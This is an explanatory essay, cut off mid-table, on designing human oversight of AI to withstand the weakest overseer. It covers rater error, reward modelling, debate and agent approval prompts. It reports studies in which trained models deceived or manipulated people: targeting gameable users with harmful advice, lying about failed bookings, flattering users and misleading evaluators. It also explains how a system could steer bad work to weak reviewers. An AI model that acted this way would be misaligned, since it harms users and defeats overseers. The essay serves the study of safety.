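# Designing oversight of AI that holds up when the weakest human overseer fails

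## What human overseers do, and what it means for one to be the weakest

In human oversight of AI, people check what an AI system produces or proposes to do, and their answer decides what happens next. An overseer is any person whose judgement an oversight scheme relies on, from contract workers who compare chatbot replies all day to a programmer who clicks "approve" to let a coding assistant run a command.

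Adding human overseers does not by itself reduce risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, warns that overseers can create an illusion of control, and that blame for a failure may shift from the designers to the overseer. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the human oversight the company's safety argument relied on was "asserted, not demonstrated". Claims about oversight usually rest on how well an average or expert overseer performs. The weakest overseer, meaning the person in the pool with the highest error rate on the cases that matter, may perform much worse.

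### Rating, judging and approving

Human raters provide the feedback in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training a model to produce what people prefer. Developers show a rater two outputs and ask which is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives a typical pair. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer.

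Training needs far more verdicts than people can supply, so developers use the recorded choices to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts how much raters would like an output. It gives each output a score *r*, and developers adjust it until the scores fit the choices under this formula:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

If two outputs have equal scores, a rater has a 50% chance of preferring either one, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring output's chance to 88%. Developers then train the original model to produce outputs that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

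*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made this method practical for large neural networks. Contractors compared pairs of video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, spending three to five seconds on each pair, and gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. The reward model supplied the feedback on the rest, so any habit it learned from a rater affected the agent's training well beyond the clips that rater saw.

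People are still paid to do this work. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, as quoted by ConductAtlas, mentions workers who choose between outputs, evaluate safety and deliberately attack the model. Where a program can test the answer, developers can replace raters with automatic checks. However, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) notes that an incomplete checker may also accept work that fails the intended task.

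Rating fails when an output has a flaw too subtle for the rater to find. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system point out the flaw. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the winner, and training rewards each system only for winning. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, so a judge who stopped there would choose Bob. Alice objects that the passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind.

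The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point simple enough to settle, rather than survey every destination. This depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". It also depends on the judge recognising flaws once they are exposed.

The third job is approving actions. An AI agent is a language model with permission to use tools that edit files, send requests or run programs. In Manual mode, Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code asks the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Products differ in what they show the user when they ask. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes some prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context, which leave the user more or less guessing,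 and others that explain the risk. Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead of each step.

People now do less of this work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), since August 2026 a second model has reviewed the agent's actions in new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. If that model blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, and the agent can't make progress, manual prompts return. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The prompts that reach a person are therefore likely to include a larger share of difficult ones.

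### The four steps of a scheme

In all three jobs, someone receives a case and gives a verdict, the scheme combines the verdicts if there are several, and something happens as a result.

| | Who gets the case | Verdict | Combination | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating for RLHF | a worker from a pool | which output is better | the reward model fits all the choices together | training favours outputs with high scores |
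| Debate | a judge, or a model that predicts judges | which side won | none with a single judge; otherwise a vote or an average | training favours the winner's behaviour |
| Agent approval | usually the user running the agent | allow or refuse | usually none | the action runs or does not |

The damage a weak overseer can do depends mostly on the process around their verdict. In RLHF, a bad label is one of thousands collected before training uses any of them. But when an overseer wrongly approves an action, such as deleting a database, the approval takes effect at once and the damage may be permanent.

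### Not looking, not knowing, and being fooled

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) offers a useful division of rater errors that applies just as well to judges and approvers. An inattentive overseer could judge the case correctly but does not look, and so approves by habit or answers at random. An incompetent overseer looks but lacks the knowledge or skill to judge. A misled overseer looks, and may know enough, but the output or the argument for it leads them to the wrong verdict. A rater who can be misled in this way is called gameable.

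Suppose an agent asks permission to run `python3 setup.py`. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this command as an example of a request that looks routine, even though approving it allows whatever code the script contains. Suppose this script deletes the user's backups. An inattentive user clicks "allow" because the last forty prompts were harmless. An incompetent user reads the whole script but cannot tell what it does. A misled user could have understood the script but trusts the agent's note that it deletes old temporary files.

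In each case the backups are gone, but the fixes have little in common. Fewer prompts and a slower pace would help the inattentive user but not the incompetent one. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with unlimited time to check them. An honest explanation of the command would help the incompetent user, but the misled user's problem was the explanation itself.

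Tests also detect some of these failures more easily than others. An inattentive overseer misses both obvious and subtle dangers, while one who lacks the skill for the task usually catches the obvious ones. An overseer who has been misled may get a perfect score on ordinary test cases, because nobody wrote those cases to deceive. Casper and colleagues classify careless mistakes as a problem that can be addressed within RLHF, but they consider tasks that are too hard to evaluate and raters who can be deceived to be fundamental limits of the method.

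When users can't judge the prompts they are shown, they may stop paying attention to them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it analysed. In 80 of them, users had let every action through without a prompt, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files (a few reports fall under both). The paper's explanation is that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to allow everything.

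### Errors that average out and errors that don't

A random error might not recur if the same person saw the same case again. A systematic error recurs on the same kind of question, so asking again, or asking similar people, does not remove it. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based training, simulates both kinds of error. One simulated rater flips its answer with a fixed probability, and another is short-sighted, giving more weight to the end of a video clip. If the first rater flips less than half the time, its majority answer will be right after it has judged the same pair many times. The short-sighted rater will keep overrating a clip that starts badly and ends well, however often it is asked.

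Whole groups can share an error of this kind. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was trained to grasp an object using ratings from people who watched it in a two-dimensional picture. The hand learned to move between the viewers and the object, which looked the same on screen as reaching for it. Adding more raters with the same view would not have helped.

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, expect random errors to average out over training and worry only about systematic ones. That seems right for training, where many verdicts are combined before they have much effect. But when a human approves individual actions, a single random lapse at the wrong prompt is enough for oversight to fail, because there are no other verdicts to average it with.

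It also matters which way an overseer errs. The miss rate is the share of bad outputs or dangerous actions that get through, and the false alarm rate is the share of good outputs or safe actions that the overseer rejects. Someone who approves everything has a miss rate of 100% and a false alarm rate of zero. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, that person is also right 99.9% of the time, which makes plain accuracy nearly useless as a measure. For the same reason, Anthropic's figure that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts cannot settle how careful they are. Most of those prompts were probably safe, and the figure leaves open how many of the dangerous ones got through with them. (When a rater compares one good answer with one bad one the distinction disappears, since preferring the bad answer also means rejecting the good one.)

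### Fifty reviewers, one of them bad

An average-case guarantee limits how often a typical overseer, or the pool as a whole, fails. A worst-case guarantee is a limit that holds no matter which overseer performs as badly as possible. The two limits can be far apart even when nearly all the overseers are good.

Take 50 reviewers. Forty-nine of them miss 5% of bad cases and one misses 60%. If cases go out at random, the miss rate is

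$$\frac{49 \times 5\% + 60\%}{50} = 6.1\%$$

Without the weak reviewer, the overall miss rate would be 5%. A manager watching only that overall rate would see about one extra miss per hundred bad cases and might reasonably have other priorities.

The miss rate can rise if the system under review influences who reviews its work. If a share *s* of its bad cases reaches the weak reviewer, the miss rate is 5% + 55% × *s*. Random assignment makes *s* 2%, which gives the 6.1% again. If *s* is 20%, the miss rate is 16%. If every bad case goes to the weak reviewer, it is 60%, nearly ten times the rate under random assignment.

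A system can influence who reviews its work without choosing a reviewer by name. It could submit work when a particular person is on duty, or resubmit rejected work. If reviewers are assigned at random and reach their verdicts independently, ten attempts at a 6.1% miss rate give a 47% chance that at least one succeeds.

The weakest overseer can be a different person for each subject. Suppose that each of the 50 reviewers misses 60% of bad cases in one subject, different for each reviewer, and 5% in the other 49. If bad cases are spread evenly over the subjects, every reviewer has an overall miss rate of 6.1%, so ranking them by that rate would not single anyone out. An AI system that can direct each case to the reviewer who is weak in its subject would still get 60% of its bad cases through.

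The 60% is an estimate, and the true figure could be worse. A stronger worst-case guarantee does not rely on it. It assumes that any set of up to *f* overseers fails completely, giving whichever verdict does the most harm on each case, and the designer works out what the scheme still prevents. The designer chooses *f* but not which overseers fail. If each case gets one reviewer, *f* = 1, and the system controls the assignment, the scheme prevents nothing. Random assignment that the system cannot influence brings the miss rate down to 6.9% (49 reviewers at 5% and one at 100%). To lower it further without improving the other 49 reviewers, the designer has to change how verdicts combine or what a single verdict can trigger.

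Published proposals mostly assume that people are usually right. Christiano and colleagues built into their reward model a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, so a rater comparing a pair with an obvious winner would choose wrongly 5% of the time. They used the same figure for every rater, although measured raters differ a good deal. Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play can settle a very large class of problems, but the judge in the proof is an algorithm that never makes mistakes. They argue that debate works with human judges above "some threshold of judge performance", but leave open whether people reach it.

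Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, modelled people more realistically by letting human answers vary at random. Their theorem covers questions that a long procedure, drawing on human judgement along the way, would answer correctly more than two-thirds of the time. If small shifts in the human answers do not change the result too much, debate produces the right answer to such questions at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate raises that figure, and people need to check only one disputed step.

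In their illustration, two models dispute whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear flaw. One predicts that three-quarters of raters would see the flaw, and wins if the actual share is close enough. Only the overall split among raters affects the result. Because human judgement defines the correct answer here, a mistake that most raters share counts as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list raters who are wrong on some subset of questions as an open problem. Later debate rules are meant to handle this by assuming a limit on the share of wrong judgements.

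Buhl and colleagues explicitly list "good human input" as one of the key assumptions of their argument, meaning that human verdicts reward correct answers reliably enough across the questions that come up. A verdict may be an average of several people's judgments. They expect this assumption to be among the hardest parts of the argument to establish, and they do not know how much systematic error would be acceptable.

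Assuming a decent judge doesn't make these results wrong, but they don't cover the case where a particular judge is no good. We can find out how a mechanism fares in that case by identifying the person whose failure would hurt it most and asking what is left of it if that person does nothing useful.

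## How much human raters differ, and how much of it is error

Two people choosing between AI answers at random would agree half the time, and real raters sometimes do only a little better. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with hired raters on 63% of pairs in the preference data Anthropic published in 2022. When 50 people recruited online compared pairs from the same data for Wu's study, they matched the recorded labels 56% of the time.

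Some newer datasets include several raters' opinions on each pair of answers. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two of them, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs, four raters per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters per pair). In 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, raters disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Agreement between raters was 0.27 in MultiPref and 0.39 in HelpSteer2, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

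### Disagreement without mistakes

Careless raters can agree with each other as often as careful ones do. Suppose that every pair has a clearly better answer, but two raters each guess on a random half of the pairs. On a quarter of the pairs both are paying attention, so they agree. On the rest at least one is guessing, so they agree half the time. Overall they agree on 25% + 37.5% = 62.5% of pairs, and a quarter of their labels are wrong.

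Now suppose that both raters read everything, but the choice is a matter of taste and three-quarters of people prefer the shorter answer. Two people picked at random will agree with probability 0.75² + 0.25², which is also 62.5%, even though neither has made a mistake. High agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are good either, since raters who all believe the same falsehood will agree perfectly.

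*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) calls the first kind of disagreement noise and the second kind signal. To find out which kind they had, Zhang and colleagues read a sample of the disputed pairs and sorted them by likely cause. They attribute more than 75% of the disagreements at least partly to causes such as length, complexity or an unclear request. In one case, raters had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word answer to the question of whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. A rater is most likely to have missed something where the AI's answers contained mistakes, which played a part in 14% of the MultiPref disagreements and 24% of the HelpSteer2 ones.

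This is decent but indirect evidence that much of the disagreement is honest. The researchers examined the answers and could not observe the raters, so they could not distinguish someone who clicked at random on the necklace question from someone who likes long answers.

Forcing people to pick one answer can also create disagreement where there was none. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysians marked each of three responses to a prompt as acceptable or not. Three people judged each of the 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent could reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

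The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had ticked "acceptable" at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses that a majority approved. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that they were judging the content.

Software that searches for bad labels can also flag a minority taste as an error. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran error-detection software on several datasets. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's data and 48% in SHP, another large human-labelled set. Nobody confirmed that the flagged labels were errors.

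### Asking the same rater twice

Asking the same person a question twice distinguishes the two cases above. The raters who guess half the time would match their own earlier answers on 62.5% of pairs, while people with settled tastes would nearly always give the same answer both times.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why comparing a rater with an expert works less well when careful people are closely divided. If they split 55 to 45 on a pair, a careful rater will side with the majority 55% of the time and one who answers at random 50%, so it takes many labels to tell them apart. On three of the paper's four datasets, an auditor would need to check roughly 100 to 500 labels per rater. Repeating questions to the same rater takes fewer checks, provided that careful people rarely change their minds, but that seems doubtful for close calls.

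In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found 683 cases where one person had rated two nearly identical items in PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. In 20% of these cases, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One rater gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the same exchange, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the AI greeted them back.

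They also used PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. When two prompts meant the same thing in different words, the same person's ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rephrased version. Inattention probably explains some of this, but Ghafouri and colleagues found inconsistencies even among raters who had passed attention checks.

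The less consistent half of the raters also scored prompts as 13 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half did. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If the stricter verdicts are right, the inconsistent raters caused the pool to miss harmful prompts more often, and collecting more labels from the same mix of people would not have fixed that.

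The stricter verdicts are not necessarily right. Part of the pattern may come from the scale, because a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing these raters would produce a better reward model.

Raters' demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural traits explained almost none of the differences in their consistency. The study can't exclude small effects, but it found no trait predictive enough for screening raters before hiring them, so developers have to measure raters' work to find the unreliable ones.

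Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check. Wu's 50 participants each picked the better of two answers and then, on some trials, had to justify the choice on a page that secretly showed the other answer. They failed to object in 91% of the 200 swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet, as "specific and accurate". The results show that people can write a plausible reason for a label they never gave, but not that the original labels were wrong, because the swaps came after the choice.

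### Scoring individual raters

When several people have labelled the same pairs of answers, a developer can estimate each person's reliability without an answer key. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) do this in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. For each pair, the possible verdicts are that the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The program estimates the true verdict on each pair from the votes, then uses those estimates to work out roughly how often each rater gets each kind of verdict right. It repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much. A rater's score is their average accuracy across the three kinds of verdict, so someone who answers at random scores about 0.33.

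MultiPref's 227 raters had a mean score of 0.646, and most fell between 0.5 and 0.8. A few scored below 0.4, which would make them barely better than chance, but Huang and colleagues found that most of these had labelled too few pairs for a stable estimate.

A simplified calculation shows how easily a rater with few labels can get a low score by chance. If raters are scored by their share of correct labels, one who is right 65% of the time has a 24% chance of scoring 0.4 or less after five labels, and a negligible chance after 200. Anyone who treats the lowest scorer in the pool as the weakest rater is therefore likely to pick a newcomer, and may overlook an experienced rater whose score of 0.5 is accurate.

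In HelpSteer2, the scores for six stand-in raters ran from 0.479 to 0.699. The published data does not identify the real raters, so Huang and colleagues grouped the labels by their position in each record, treating all the first labels as one rater's work, all the second labels as another's, and so on. Each group likely mixes many people, in which case the best and worst individuals are probably further apart than these scores suggest.

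The method also assumes that each pair has a true verdict and that the votes indicate it. A rater with unusual tastes will therefore get a low score, while a mistake that nearly everyone makes will not lower anyone's score. Huang and colleagues give raters who score as reliable more weight in training, which helps only to the extent that the scores measure reliability rather than conformity.

### A reliability parameter for each rater

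The standard reward model treats all raters as interchangeable. A common extension, which Liu and colleagues describe in their statistical survey of RLHF, gives rater *i* a reliability parameter β:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(\beta_i\,[r(A) - r(B)]\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function σ, called the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. With β = 1, this is the formula for an ordinary reward model. If answer A leads by two points, a rater with β = 1 picks it 88% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 picks it 73% of the time. A rater with β = 0 picks it 50% of the time whatever the lead, because the rewards drop out of the formula. A rater with β = −1 picks it only 12% of the time, so they usually choose the worse answer. They may have read the rating scale backwards or be choosing worse answers on purpose.

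The last two raters do different kinds of damage. Suppose a developer has ten raters, each labels many pairs with a true gap of two points, and the developer fits one reward model on the assumption that everyone has β = 1. The fitted gap depends on how many of the ten are bad and in what way:

| Bad raters out of ten | Fitted gap if they guess (β = 0) | Fitted gap if they reverse (β = −1) |
|---|---|---|
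| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.47 | −0.63 |

Raters who guess shrink the better answer's lead, but however many there are, it stays ahead as long as at least one rater is paying attention and there are enough labels to detect the difference. Raters who pick the answer they should reject cancel out the good raters, and once they are in the majority, the reward model learns to score the worse answer higher.

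Fitting a separate β for each rater could in principle correct for both, but multiplying every β and every reward by −1 leaves the formula's predictions unchanged. The data can therefore show that two groups of raters favor opposite choices, but the developer has to assume which group is right, and usually assumes it is the larger one.

A single β also can't represent a rater whose reliability depends on the subject. For example, a rater who judges recipes well but is fooled by fluent, false medical answers has a positive β for recipes and a negative β for medicine. Liu and colleagues describe versions in which β varies with the type of prompt.

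### What wrong labels do to the trained model

To test the effect of bad labels, Wu reversed a random share of the labels in Anthropic's 2022 data, about 160,000 training pairs, and then trained reward models on it. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy on held-out pairs by 0.9 percentage points. With 30% reversed, that model still picked the human-preferred answer more than 61% of the time.

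The average reward gap between preferred and rejected answers shrank much faster. It halved when Wu reversed 16% of the labels for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. This fits the arithmetic above. Reversing 30% of labels at random has the same average effect as replacing 60% of them with coin flips, which shrinks the gap without changing which answer scores higher. A developer can offset a smaller gap by rescaling the rewards, but the gap also shrinks relative to the reward model's other errors, such as scoring longer answers higher. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

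To see whether this affected the answers users would get, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used the damaged reward models to pick the best. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the picks. As the share of reversed labels rose, the chosen answers got worse, and at 50% they were no better than random picks. Yet the damaged models' scores for their own picks kept rising as they had more answers to choose from, so a developer watching only those scores would have thought the selection was working.

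Which labels were wrong also mattered. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest winner, the reward model's preference changed on 23% of test pairs. Reversing the labels on the closest 30% changed it on 40%, nearly as many as reversing half of all labels at random. Wu attributes this to close pairs contributing more than their share to what the reward model learns. Careless raters are also hardest to distinguish from careful ones on these pairs.

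*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similarly gradual decline. Replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered a reward model's score on RewardBench, a standard test, from 0.843 to 0.757. Replacing all of them lowered it to 0.532, close to chance. Scores on the safety questions fell less than the average, perhaps because unsafe answers are often easy to recognise.

These results are reassuring about a few inattentive raters in a large pool. They are less reassuring about raters who share a bias, because most of the experiments introduced errors at random. The percentages also count only the errors added to data that already contained some, so they do not show how much total error is safe.

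### Spam and borrowed accounts

In some projects the problem went well beyond a few inattentive people. Scale AI, which supplies human-made training data, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" that was meant to employ specialists to help train Google's AI systems. Contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and ChatGPT-written text between March 2023 and April 2024, according to an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents. Landymore summarises the investigation in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*.

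Former workers told Inc. that the projects often required degrees that nobody verified. Many spammers got paid, and some whom Scale AI caught came back by disguising their location. One former manager recalled the company assigning 800 spammers to a single team. Supervisors were advised to run submissions through a tool that detects machine-written text. Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before anything reached customers. How much spam reached Google's models is not publicly known.

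Pasted chatbot answers are a particular problem for the measurements described earlier. Raters who send their comparisons to the same chatbot will agree with one another and probably give the same answer when a question is repeated. They could easily get higher reliability scores than people who do the work themselves, while repeating the chatbot's mistakes.

People also buy and sell rater accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes Facebook and WhatsApp groups that trade verified accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Pay depends on the country where the account is registered, so an American or European account is worth more. Buyers use services that make their connection appear to come from a home in the right country. In other cases the registered owner keeps the account and splits the wages with whoever does the work. One worker in Kenya told the reporters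 that a Canadian owner paid him half.

The size of this market is unclear, and some sellers are swindlers. The reporters paid 100 dollars for an account, were asked for another 50, and never received the account. Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that every contributor must pass identity verification and that it investigates suspicious accounts, but it did not directly say whether the people who sign up are the ones doing the work.

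When someone works on a borrowed account, the platform's records describe the account rather than the person, who may be competent and perhaps better than the owner. A stranger can take over a good score, and a banned rater can return with a clean history. One Kenyan who managed a team of such workers said that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. A designer who allows for up to five bad raters is usually counting accounts, so one person with 40 accounts would count as 40 raters, eight times the limit.

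## How training finds the raters who can be fooled

When Wu reversed training labels, the errors stayed in those labels. In ordinary RLHF, the model also produces new outputs as it trains, and the ones that score well become more common, including bad outputs whose flaws the raters didn't notice.

Suppose that 90% of a model's bad answers have an obvious flaw and 10% have a subtle one. Raters catch 90% of the obvious flaws and 10% of the subtle ones, so they miss 18% of bad answers. If the next version of the model repeats only the bad answers they missed, half of them will have subtle flaws, and the same raters will miss 50% of the total. One round later they will miss 82%, even though they are as careful as before. The model may well give fewer bad answers overall, but the raters will miss most of those that remain.

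In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) apply this argument to AI agents that do AI safety research. They argue that training for human approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch, even if the agents don't intend to deceive anyone. They expect this to matter most on tasks without clear criteria, where human judgement is systematically flawed. The agents may also make unfamiliar errors that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the purpose of the test to the model taking it.

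### How many gameable raters it takes

The calculation above treats all raters as alike. Suppose instead that a share *p* of them are gameable. Some bad behaviour, such as praising a user's worst idea, raises the model's score by *D* when a gameable rater judges it and lowers it by *L* when anyone else does. If the model behaves the same way with everybody, its average score changes by

$$pD - (1-p)L$$

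This is positive only if

$$p > \frac{L}{D+L}$$

If *D* and *L* are equal, the behaviour earns a net reward only when more than half of the raters are gameable. If gameable raters reward it three times as strongly as the others punish it, the threshold falls to a quarter. Below the threshold, the careful raters' penalties outweigh the gameable raters' rewards, so training discourages the behaviour towards everyone.

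A model that can recognise gameable raters can use the behaviour only with them. It then gains *D* from each of them and never loses *L*, so its average score rises by *pD*, which is positive for any *p* above zero.

Recognition will usually be imperfect. Suppose that a cue, such as an anxious tone, appears with probability *h* in gameable raters and *f* in the rest, and that the model misbehaves only when it detects the cue. Its average score changes by *phD* − (1 − *p*)*fL*, so misbehaving pays when

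$$\frac{h}{f} > \frac{1-p}{p} \times \frac{L}{D}$$

With *D* = *L* and *p* = 2%, the right-hand side is 49, so the cue must fire at least 49 times as often on gameable raters as on others for the model to break even.

| Gameable share of raters | Break-even ratio if *D* = *L* | Break-even ratio if *D* = 3*L* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 1.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 3 |
| 2% | 49 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 333 |

Weaker cues can combine to reach a ratio of 49. Two independent cues are enough if each is seven times as common among gameable raters as among others, and a long conversation contains many cues.

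The condition shows which way training pushes the behaviour, but not how far it spreads. In the standard mathematical description of RLHF, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(λ*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one. Here *r* is the answer's reward, and λ is larger when developers let the model drift further from its starting point. If 1% of a model's answers are flattering and they score two points more than honest ones, the share of flattering answers rises to 7% at λ = 1 and to 80% at λ = 3.

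Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this description to work out when training makes a model more sycophantic, that is, more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They show that a few sycophantic answers with very high rewards can outweigh a lower average reward. Suppose that a tenth of answers are flattering. Most score one point less than honest answers, but one in twenty flattering answers scores four points more. Flattering answers score lower on average, and at λ = 0.5 their share falls slightly, to 9.5%. At λ = 1 it rises to 25%, and at λ = 2 to 94%. A developer who tested the model only after light training would conclude that flattery was declining.

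### Two users in a hundred

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training would find a small minority of users who can be gamed. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that behaved safely in nearly all of their tests before this training. Other language models played the users and scored its replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the model held 160 conversations. The researchers treated the top-scoring sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, trained the model towards the first group and away from the second, and began the next round with the updated model.

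They built four settings:

- In a therapy chat, users wanted encouragement for a harmful habit such as drinking, gambling or theft.
- In a booking service, the booking tool failed every time, and users could not see the error message.
- In an advice chat, users were wondering whether to try something risky for the first time.
- In a political chat, users asked questions that gave away their own views.

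At first every user was gameable, and harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy model encouraged drug use and violence. The booking model claimed that failed bookings had gone through, the advice model left out the risks, and the political model agreed with extreme opinions.

Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users sensible. The model could read notes from each user's earlier sessions, which described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage those users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

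After a training run in which 10% of users were gameable, the researchers tested the model on two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The model told him to take some methamphetamine when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When the notes described him as willing to examine his addiction, it helped him look for other ways to get through the week.

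The notes were close to a perfect cue, so the condition predicts that misbehaving would increase the model's reward. The selection rule probably also helped the model learn to misbehave. Two per cent of 160 conversations is about three, and each round used only the ten highest-scoring conversations as good examples. If all three made the top ten, 2% of the users supplied nearly a third of the examples that the model learned to imitate.

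In follow-up runs, half of the users were gameable, and the notes about users no longer described anyone as gullible. In one run, gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, and the model learned to target the gameable users even faster than before. Removing obviously sensitive information from a user's profile is therefore not enough, because the model can use any trait that correlates with being gameable as a cue.

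In another run there were no notes, and both kinds of user opened with the same messages, so the model could only tell them apart by how they replied. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of the others. At that ratio of 3.75, harmful behavior raises the model's expected reward when half of users are gameable. With *D* = *L*, it would lower expected reward if fewer than about 21% were gameable. A model might become more selective as gameable users became rarer, but this run gives little evidence about what would happen if only 2% of users were gameable.

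Standard tests would have missed most of this because their questions didn't contain the cue. Scores on benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed even when all users were gameable, and when 2% of therapy users were gameable, they matched the original model's scores.

Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy chat, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. The researchers also used GPT-4o-mini to veto harmful conversations before training, which often reduced the harm. In the booking service, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to recognise as a problem.

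Williams and colleagues acknowledge that all of the users were simulated and some of the settings were artificial. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They argue that the result matters as long as a small fraction of real people give feedback like this. That seems right about *p*, but the sizes of *D* and *L* also came from the simulation, and real people might reward bad advice less or punish it more.

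Later work suggests that larger models are not reliably safer. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters in three of the four settings, again with simulated users, half of them gameable. In the therapy chat, larger models exploited gameable users less and earned high scores with safe replies. In the advice and political chats, where the model had to infer the type of user from their writing style, larger models exploited gameable users more. Most safety benchmarks did not predict which models would exploit them.

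Eshuijs and colleagues also used a different training method, which compares five answers to the same prompt. A model that almost never gives a harmful answer will rarely give one among those five, so training has few chances to reinforce it. Picking the extremes from 160 conversations gives a rare harmful answer a much better chance of being copied. How developers select examples may therefore matter as much as the number of gameable raters.

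### Fooling people the model knows nothing about

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. They then gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience ten minutes to judge each program.

The reading task used two reward models, one that imitated people's verdicts on similar answers and one based on general chatbot preferences. The programming task rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

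| | Miss rate before and after RLHF | Overall error rate before and after | Evaluators whose error rate rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 41% → 65% | 43% → 59% | 71% |
| Reading, general reward | 47% → 70% | 41% → 48% | 76% |
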